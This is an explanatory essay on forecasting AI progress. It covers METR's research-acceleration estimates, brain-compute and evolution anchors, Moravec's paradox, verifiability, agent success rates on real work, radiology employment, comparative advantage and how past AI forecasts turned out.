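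The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano give spending a larger role. Naam reports that, in their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and how much came from AI remains open. This does not directly contradict METR, which firmly ruled out only training compute. Developers also pay for experiments, data, staff and AI agents. At OpenAI, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the company's list prices. An economist can count that money as spending while METR counts the work it buys as a contribution from AI, so both could be right.

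Employees' own estimates do little to separate the two. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. If AI did half the work 12 times as fast and the other half took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast.

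Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the details would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Cotra also called for far more concrete evidence.

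METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress in the following 12 months. It was not confident in its view of the bottlenecks, which had changed several times as more detailed information came in.

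## Judging tasks by their difficulty instead of by the record

METR can extend a trend only where some models already succeed. For tasks on which every model scores zero, Erdil suggests estimating what the task demands and comparing that with what developers have. He bases the estimate on the human brain, because it is a physical system of roughly known size that can do the task.

### What a brain has to work with

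In March 2025 Erdil listed four conditions that together should be enough to build a neural network for any mental task people can do. He measured computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

| Condition | Amount | Where the number comes from | Met by March 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing to run the network | 10^15 FLOP per second | Rough estimate for the brain | Yes |
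| Computing to train it | 10^24 FLOP | The same rate over the billion seconds or so that a person lives by the age of 30 | Yes, since about 2023 |
| A compact learning algorithm | Much smaller than 100 megabytes, and much less than 10^45 FLOP to discover | The size of the genome, and physical limits on how much computation evolution could have involved | No |
| Training data | As much as a person takes in over a lifetime | Human learning | Yes, for most tasks |

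The best AI systems already used about as much computing as a brain, or more, and far more data, but they were still worse than people at many tasks. Erdil concluded by elimination that the brain must have a better learning algorithm.

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) argues that the genome is too small to store the strength of every connection in the brain. A brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, but the genome holds less than one gigabyte. It therefore has room only for the brain's general layout and its rules for learning. On this view, evolution amounted to a search for a good learner, and the training happens within each person's lifetime.

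The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power, and Erdil expects the first human-level systems to work that way.

### From a range to a probability

Nobody knows how much computing developers must spend before they find an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that the total lies somewhere between what they have already spent, which he puts at 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP, and his limit for evolution, 10^45. He gives every tenfold step in that range the same chance of being the one that succeeds. He also expects the total spent to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which is three steps. Starting from 10^30, there are 15 steps in all, so the chance of success is

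(33 − 30) / (45 − 30) = 3/15 = 20%.

He halves this in case the model is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the real chance is significantly higher, since extra computing power can compensate for a worse algorithm, but he does not say how much higher.

If developers have used only 10^26 operations, the range has 19 steps and the chance falls to 16%, or 8% after halving. The chance also depends on the upper end of the range. The evolution estimate in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report is 10^41. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated a limit of 2 × 10^40 from the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They used the energy efficiency of the human body, whereas Erdil's method assumes the least energy per operation that physics allows.

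| Already spent | Limit of 10^45 | Limit of 10^41 | Limit of 2 × 10^40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 20% | 27% | 29% |
| 10^26 | 16% | 20% | 21% |

The answers are fairly close together, but only because they all depend on the assumption that each step is equally likely, and there is little evidence for that. Someone who suspects that good learning algorithms are easy to find could put half the probability on the first three steps, and the argument doesn't rule this out. The calculation also uses no facts about any particular task, so it gives the same 20% for proving theorems and for folding shirts.

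Another objection is that evolution on Earth may have been lucky. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that observers will always find that intelligent life evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. Erdil had raised the same problem in an earlier post, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. If only one Earth-like planet in a billion produces intelligence, the limit should be a billion times higher, at 10^54, and the 20% chance falls to 12.5%. But he also gave a reason to expect a much smaller correction. If intelligence depends on about ten unlikely steps, extra time makes each step more likely, so running evolution a hundred times longer on one planet could help as much as adding 10^20 planets. The limit would then rise only to 10^47, and the chance would be 18%.

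### How much computing does a brain do?

The figure of 10^15 FLOP per second is also uncertain. The roboticist Hans Moravec made some of the best-known early estimates. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second.

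Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his estimate had already changed twice. It was 10^12 in 1974, when he compared switching in brains and computer circuits. It rose to 10^13 in the 1980s, when he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and to 10^14 when he scaled by volume instead.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The method he relied on most counts the signals that cross the brain's synapses, between 10^13 and 10^15 each second, and allows up to 100 operations for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He concluded that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 at under 10%. He also noted that the retina does much more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating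 motion. Scaling up from neural networks that imitate the retina more fully gives 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain, though he considered this weak evidence.

If the true figure is 10^17, the training requirement rises from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Developers' computing grows so quickly that this hundredfold increase would push the forecast date back by only a few years. The missing algorithm is a much bigger source of uncertainty.

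### Proof that it can be done, but not when

Carlsmith compares the brain to an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to cross the river, and fewer might do. But you can't learn to build a bridge by counting its bricks. By the early 2000s, several supercomputers exceeded Moravec's 1980s estimate of the brain's computing power, and nobody knew how to make them think.

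Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, calls predicting AI's arrival from comparisons with the brain "the trick that never works". He argues that the date depends on the growth of computing power, the growth of knowledge about algorithms, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of that knowledge. Moravec could plot only the first of these. Yudkowsky thinks the brain gives us good reason to expect human-level AI eventually but doesn't help us predict when. In 1999, the futurist Ray Kurzweil used reasoning similar to Moravec's, combining an estimate of 10^16 operations per second for the brain with the falling price of chips to predict human-level AI in 2029.

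Cotra's report was the most elaborate attempt of this kind. She used several biological quantities, or "anchors", from the computing in one human brain to that in all of evolution, as guesses at how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI. She combined these with the growth of computing to estimate a 50% chance of such AI by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander (2026) argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the anchors held up well and that the main error was in the rate of growth. Cotra had expected effective computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years to close at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

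*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that averaging several guesses doesn't help if nobody understands what they are guessing at. Over 90% of the computing in the evolution anchor took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms, and according to the reply there is no reason why this should have any bearing on how humans evolved. Erdil's upper limit has the same weakness. Even if the anchors are right, they give a date only when combined with a trend, so an error in the trend carries over into the forecast.

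Comparisons with the brain can also lead to pessimism. In *The encroachment of artificial intelligence*, written in the days of GPT-3, Granger argued that artificial networks share few properties with real brain circuits and that their limitations were "likely to persist for many years". He named reasoning as one of their weaknesses. Language models have since become far better at reasoning without developers copying the circuits he described.

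### Moravec's paradox

The brain may be more useful for predicting the order in which machines learn tasks. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution, which has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at perceiving and moving that they do not notice how difficult these skills are.

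Erdil adds that a skill must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Basic communication is old, but being good at it is of little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it, so evolution improved it slowly. He also explains that people misjudge difficulty because they call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of everyone else, as in mathematics, but evolution has left little variation in the skills it improved most. A large gap between typical and outstanding people with the same training therefore suggests that machines will learn the task early, as does plentiful training data.

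In December 2024 he used this reasoning to predict which work AI would automate first. His list included the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing novels, making music and digital art, and much of what senior managers do remotely. He expected the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He did not include teachers and pharmacists in this later group because, although they work in person, they do not need unusual dexterity.

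By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and agents could complete software tasks that take a person about a week. Robots were well behind. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the company Figure reported in September that its humanoids completed 56% of trials of household tasks, such as folding towels, in 30 unfamiliar homes. Fung writes in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that no robot can reliably do laundry from start to finish. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands already match or surpass human dexterity, but doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years.

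Erdil's order was therefore right for mathematics, software and robots, but it was not a very risky prediction, because language models were already writing code in 2024 and OpenAI's o3 had just raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. His view of science was bolder. Eloundou and colleagues had found that tasks requiring scientific skills were less exposed to language models, and Erdil argued that these tasks should be easier for AI than they looked. The results in mathematics support his view, at least for the part of science that needs no laboratory.

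Other cases do not fit. Recognising objects is an ancient skill, but machines became good at it soon after 2012, about a decade before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation. Robots are also improving through data, so they may not stay behind for long. Without Figure's dataset of human behaviour, the same system completed only 9% of the household trials.

Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, says that nobody has tested the paradox. He thinks it seems true because AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Suppose 100 tasks are split evenly among the four combinations of easy and hard, so that human and machine difficulty are unrelated. If you remove the 50 tasks that researchers find uninteresting, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for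 machines, and vice versa. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* similarly concludes that the two kinds of difficulty are poorly aligned rather than opposite. This objection is strong against the slogan but weaker against Erdil's version, which ranks tasks by evolutionary history and data instead of by how hard people find them.

### Can a machine check the answer?

In an essay published in January, Narayanan suggests that the real limit on machine reasoning may be the lack of a way to check it. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which ones it won, but nobody can score millions of legal arguments that way. He also calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth, but that claim is now out of date in mathematics, where Lean can check a proof automatically.

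Two AI researchers had already based forecasts on whether a task's results can be checked. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy writes that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a task would be automated was whether someone could specify it in rules, which is close to what Autor and colleagues meant by "routine". He argues that the best predictor now is whether a machine can practise the task. The machine must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each.

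Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify. A task is easiest to verify when everyone agrees on what counts as a good answer, and when a check takes seconds, can be run on many answers at once, tracks quality closely and can rank one answer above another. If a check takes ten seconds, a thousand computers can score 8.6 million attempts a day, whereas finding out whether a new diet is healthy takes years. People can also make a task easier to check, and so by Wei's rule easier to train AI to do, by preparing an answer key or software tests in advance.

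Checkability and evolutionary history often predict the same thing, but not always.

| Task | Prediction from evolution | Prediction from checkability | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Early | Early | AI has solved famous open problems |
| Writing software | Early | Early | Agents can finish some week-long tasks |
| Running 100 metres | Late | Early | A robot ran it in 8.64 seconds, faster than the human record |
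| Household chores | Late | Late | 56% of Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes |

Running is an ancient skill, but it is easy to time, and the track never changes. Laundry, by contrast, changes shape whenever the robot touches it, and someone has to crumple the shirts again before the next attempt. The sprint suggests that progress depends more on how easily a task can be checked than on how old the skill is, though running on a track is only a small part of what people do with their legs.

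We can't predict when a problem will be solved from how easy its solutions are to check. Lean could check a proof that settles P versus NP just as well as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has settled P versus NP. A model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, however easy its answers are to check. Wei predicted that any solvable problem with all five properties would be solved within a few years, but any failure could be excused by saying that the problem wasn't solvable.

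The two criteria differ most on writing novels and senior management. Erdil expects AI to make early progress on both, while Karpathy expects creative and strategic work to lag because machines cannot easily practise it. For tasks without an automatic check, Karpathy thinks developers must rely on imitation or on skills carrying over from other tasks. Rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index, which is judged by humans, suggest that this may be enough for some of these tasks.

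## From test scores to real work

Higher test scores matter to an employer only if AI systems also finish more of the work. Some of the best public evidence on this comes from AI companies, whose researchers now give agents a large part of their daily work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), agents working without human help in October completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. On the logistic curve, these gains equal about 1.0 and 1.3 units of ability in seven months.

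The averages combine very different kinds of work. OpenAI published some of the rates below. The rates for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
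| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

How easily work can be checked doesn't explain this order very well. Engineers can test inference code and time how fast it runs, yet agents did worst at writing it. Task length may explain some of the differences, if researchers hand over longer tasks in some categories than in others.

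In earlier figures that OpenAI published in September, also under the title *Research acceleration* (2026), people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A success rate that includes such help measures what people and agents achieve together, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how much work agents could do alone.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

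In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses company data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He puts the 80% time horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates based on the capability index are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

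Part of the gap comes from how people estimate human completion times. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such a specialist, correcting for a tenfold difference in speed would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about three. Nobody has shown that the correction is that large, but even a smaller one would account for much of the difference.

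The choice of an 80% success rate matters too. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for faulty tools, but the result still depends on how common these problems are.

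OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the trend. The table below is based on METR's logistic curve, drawn through two points for each month, one for each group of tasks. Each group's task length is taken as the geometric mean of the endpoints of its range, which gives 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
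| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. The 80% figures are less reliable because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Still, the same records can show rapid progress or near-stagnation, depending on the success rate a forecaster chooses. An employer who can easily discard failed attempts will care more about the 50% horizon than the 80% horizon.

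The most common reply to Naam is that researchers change what they delegate as agents improve. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Suppose agents improve from 40% to 60% on clearly specified tasks and from 10% to 30% on vague ones, while the share of vague tasks rises from 20% to 70%. The overall success rate rises only from 34% to 39%, although agents have gained 20 points on both kinds of task.

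The success rate can also overstate progress. If researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and delegate more of those, the rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in delegation may have affected its numbers. To measure progress properly, the company would have to give old and new agents the same sample of real requests.

Naam's data are therefore strong evidence that a nine-hour benchmark horizon does not mean agents can reliably do a nine-hour piece of office work. They are much weaker evidence that progress on real work is slow. Even if his factor of 33 is correct, it amounts to about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's rate and a little over two years at the rate in the table.

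### Work that needs judgement

Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program can score, but much of a researcher's job is deciding what is worth doing. In the November update to METR's time horizons, Kinniment and colleagues therefore included a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. In another, they had to rate philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

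Press accounts of the evaluation task differ. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal writes that none was good enough for METR to use. This is a milder criticism, since a flawed design can still contain a useful idea. Both report that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task. The rating is consistent with these criticisms if METR set the bar below its standard for an evaluation it would actually run, but neither account explains where the bar was.

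The change over time is clearer, since METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a few ratings on one task aren't enough to estimate a rate of progress, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

OpenAI's researchers reported a similar division of labour. According to iXBT, they said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, though some researchers who worked on pretraining had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent. One of them thought he was still better than the agent at recognising which ideas deserved attention, but he was not at all confident that this would last.

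METR has also tried to measure open-ended research by its cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent produce the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones. METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours of work to make training 1% faster, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

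METR then ran six models on the same problem with a budget of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. By METR's estimate of human costs, people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so the better ones were cost-effective only for small improvements.

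This measure gives partial credit and counts the cost of failed experiments, which ordinary benchmarks usually leave out. But the human figure is very uncertain because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and on estimates by an AI model. It also comes from a single contest, and newer models may already do better.

### Low scores on realistic work

In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that agents had similar time horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. METR also notes that in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test built from paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed at it, even though price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer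 needs.

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, consists of long assignments in eleven fields, including biology, chip design, trading, software, finance and law. Under30CEO reports that the best model, Opus 5.5, scored 12%. In one finance assignment, the model plays an analyst on a private equity fund's purchase of about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. GDPval, an older OpenAI benchmark, included all the necessary details in the prompt, so it didn't test the search for information that is a large part of many office jobs.

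Nearly every model scored zero in both finance and law. GDPx weights each field equally, so a model that scored 12% overall with zeros in those two fields must have averaged almost 15% in the other nine. A law firm and a chip designer should therefore draw different conclusions from the same overall score. Safety filters, which block requests that look dangerous, also lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity, so the results partly reflect what developers allow their models to do.

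The Remote Labor Index shows why the best GDPx score, 12%, is a poor forecast of future scores. The best score on the index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, a gain of about 3.3 units of ability on the logistic curve. If the best GDPx score rose at the same rate on that curve, it would pass 50% in about eight months.

There are two reasons not to treat that calculation as a prediction. The freelance projects came with a brief and the necessary files, whereas in GDPx the model often has to work out which files matter. METR also notes that benchmark developers mostly create tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Scores on such tasks will tend to rise quickly, while performance on other work may improve more slowly.

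### Does AI make programmers faster?

A randomised trial can measure AI's effect on workers directly. In its first such trial, in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

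The trial was good evidence about those developers and the tools of that time. It also showed that programmers can be badly wrong about whether AI is helping them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, says that newer models do speed developers up materially, but that the size of the effect has become hard to measure. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. Others withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. For example, if AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 50% on the rest, the average saving is 30%. But if the developer withholds three-quarters of the tasks that benefit most, the trial will measure a saving of only 18%.

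Developers also began to run several agents at once. If three agents each take an hour on a task that used to take the developer an hour, the time per task has not changed, but the developer finishes three tasks in that hour instead of one. A trial that records only the time per task would not show this gain.

More code does not always mean more usable code, though. METR found in a later note that project maintainers would have rejected many of the agents' changes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. Code can pass those tests but ignore a project's conventions or be hard to read, and then someone has to spend time fixing it.

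### Why there are still radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Reading a scan means recognising patterns, which neural networks had recently become very good at.

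By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised hundreds of AI programs for radiology. Most did one fairly narrow task, such as marking possible lung nodules, measuring an organ, or moving a scan with a suspected stroke to the front of the queue. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, which involved about 80,000 women, software sorted the scans by risk so that most needed one radiologist instead of two. This cut the number of readings by 44%, and the radiologists found at least as many cancers as with the standard two readers.

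Yet demand for radiologists grew. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016. American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and average pay was nearly 50% higher than ten years earlier. Hinton later said he had been talking only about reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

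Radiologists at hospitals in Vancouver spent about 36% of their working day reading images, according to a study that timed them. They also discussed cases with other doctors, supervised examinations, performed procedures and taught. If software took over all the reading and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many patients. Hospitals would then need just as many radiologists if patient numbers grew by about 56%, and more if they grew faster. Cheaper and quicker scans can lead doctors to order more of them, and ageing populations add to demand with or without the software.

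Rules also slow the change. A hospital may need a doctor to sign each report, and insurers may refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked. So the number of radiologists in 2025 is poor evidence of how well software could read scans.

The job is not safe forever either. The calculation assumes that machines never take on the other 64% of the work and that employers leave the job as it is. Coey, in *On Jaggedness*, treats a job as a sequence of tasks in which one weak step can spoil the whole. If an agent is 95% reliable on three steps and 30% reliable on a fourth, it completes all four only 26% of the time. If a person does the fourth step without error, the success rate rises to 86%. Coey expects employers to break jobs up so that machines can do the parts they are good at, and to design new sequences of work that suit machines. A forecaster who assumes that jobs will keep their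 present shape may underestimate automation, even with perfect knowledge of what machines can do at each step.

### What would be left for people?

Susskind expects machines to keep taking over human tasks, but he argues that some paid work could remain for people even if machines eventually did every economically useful task better. None of his three reasons depends on a weakness in the machines.

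Comparative advantage can leave work for people even when machines are better at all of it. Imagine that in an hour a machine can prepare 100 sets of accounts or give 10 haircuts, while a person can prepare one set of accounts or give two haircuts. The machine is faster at both, but in the time it takes to give one haircut, it could prepare ten sets of accounts, whereas a person could prepare only half a set. If there are too few machines to do everything, it makes sense to use them for accounts and leave at least some of the haircuts to people.

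The argument does not guarantee a decent wage. Customers who care only about the result won't pay a person more for a haircut than a machine would cost. The machine gives five times as many haircuts an hour, so the person can earn at most a fifth of its hourly cost. That limit is $40 an hour if the machine costs $200 because its time is scarce and valuable, but it falls to $1 if machines become plentiful and cost $5. Susskind accepts this weakness. Comparative advantage shows that there may be tasks for people to do, but not how many, or whether they would pay enough to live on.

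Another reason is that customers may prefer a person. Susskind points out that people value the process of making something as well as the finished product. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a person painted it. People also enjoy watching others push the limits of human ability, which helps explain why chess has become more popular since computers surpassed the best players. Sometimes they want empathy from another person.

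Such preferences can protect an activity without creating many jobs. Millions of people can watch the same few grandmasters, so a very popular game may support only a small number of professionals. Someone who prefers a human tutor may still choose a machine if the human costs a hundred times as much. Tastes may also change as people grow up with machines that teach or comfort them well.

Susskind's remaining reason is moral. People may believe that a human ought to make some decisions, such as whether to send a defendant to prison, using their own judgement, even if a machine would decide more consistently. He warns that all three reasons have limits as AI keeps improving. Insisting on human judgement may also preserve less work than it seems. A judge who must personally decide every sentence could still let machines do the research, summarise the evidence and draft the ruling, so a court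 would need far fewer people to hear the same number of cases.

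## How past forecasts turned out

In 1960, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People often quote the line, usually from his 1965 book, to show how wild early forecasts were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that Simon was describing what would be technically possible. Simon reasoned from comparative advantage that people would keep some manual jobs and those that depend on meeting others face to face, because machines would have the smallest advantage there. Machines in 1980 fell far short of the capabilities he forecast, but he did not predict that human work would disappear.

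### Optimists and sceptics in the 1960s

In 1957 Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of AI, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. Neither man had a measured trend to extend. Muehlhauser suggests that some early researchers were optimistic because they thought chess contained the core of all intelligence, or that it would be fairly easy to learn how the mind works. Both guesses about the problem's difficulty were wrong.

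In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good estimated the difficulty more explicitly. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those were spent in human form, so Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more to build, and one equal to a baby Newton only slightly more than that. He guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970, he had postponed the date for such a machine by about 16 years, to 1994.

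Not everyone in the field made forecasts like those of Simon, Minsky and Good. Muehlhauser found that most early papers on AI gave no dates. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that, and only the last group can still be right. The most extreme quotation from the period may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

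At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs described what computers were bad at. The AI pioneer John McCarthy objected: "His picture is static. It is based on computers as they are today". McCarthy was right about the weakness in Pierce's method, but Pierce's low expectations better predicted the next few decades. A static assessment does well when progress is slow, even if the person making it doesn't know why progress is slow.

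Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, agreed with Pierce but gave a reason. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, whose individual components did jobs that were hard to describe. He thought designing one would take "very penetrating insights". In 1963 he added that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells within a decade or two. Modern neural networks fit his description well, and they took about half a century to develop. Muehlhauser thinks that a careful student of the field at the time would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce.

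### Hanson's rate of progress

*AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson, 2012) based its forecast of a century or more on a rate of progress rather than on impressions. Most of the researchers Hanson asked thought their subfield had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities in the past twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. The remaining distance would take another 380 years at 5% per twenty years, or 180 years at 10%.

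It is too early to score Hanson's forecast, but it already looks much too slow for language. In 2013 Claire Cardie told him that natural language processing had come 20% of the way toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years, which implies another eighty years at that pace. Less than ten years later, chatbots could hold fluent conversations. The answers about robots have been more accurate so far. Aaron Dollar said in 2014 that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way, and robots still struggle with laundry.

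If a field had covered 5% of the way to human-level ability in the twenty years to 2012, it would need another 380 years at that pace. If its pace then began to double every five years, it would need only about 29. That is close to the thirty or forty years that AI experts gave when surveys asked them directly for a date. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* tries to explain why those direct answers differ so much from extrapolations of past progress. By 2016, four of Hanson's respondents had reported an acceleration, and three of them placed it within the previous five years. Forecasts that still used the 2012 answers relied on an old estimate of the rate of progress.

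The sample was also small and informal. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts it at about 15 people and adds that some subfields important to human-level AI might not exist yet. Hanson asked about fields as people had defined them twenty years earlier, so that respondents could not pick out whatever had since gone well. This was sensible, but it left out new fields, where progress might be fastest.

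### Dates from AI researchers

Katja Grace's surveys are much easier to score because she asked about specific tasks. In 2016, 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks. Grace asked 740 researchers the same questions in 2022, most of them new to the survey. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median answers with what had happened by 2023. The last column below also includes later events.

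| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | Done in 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Done in 2023 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | Done in 2022 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not done by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Robots still unreliable in late 2026 |
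| Prove a theorem fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Done in 2026 |

By Alexander's count, the 2016 researchers predicted six tasks too early and six too late. The 2022 group did far worse. AI did nine tasks sooner than they expected, including three it had already done before the survey. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT did another five, which the researchers had predicted would take four to ten years.

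Alexander's explanation is that people without a worked-out view choose a wait that sounds reasonable, and choose much the same wait whenever they are asked. In the six years between the surveys, the median task's forecast date moved back by three years. A panel that always says "about six years" will be accurate if it is asked six years before machines can do the task, but far off if it is asked again just before they can. The forecasts also depended heavily on the wording of the question. In 2016 the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but when Grace asked about every occupation instead, it was 2138.

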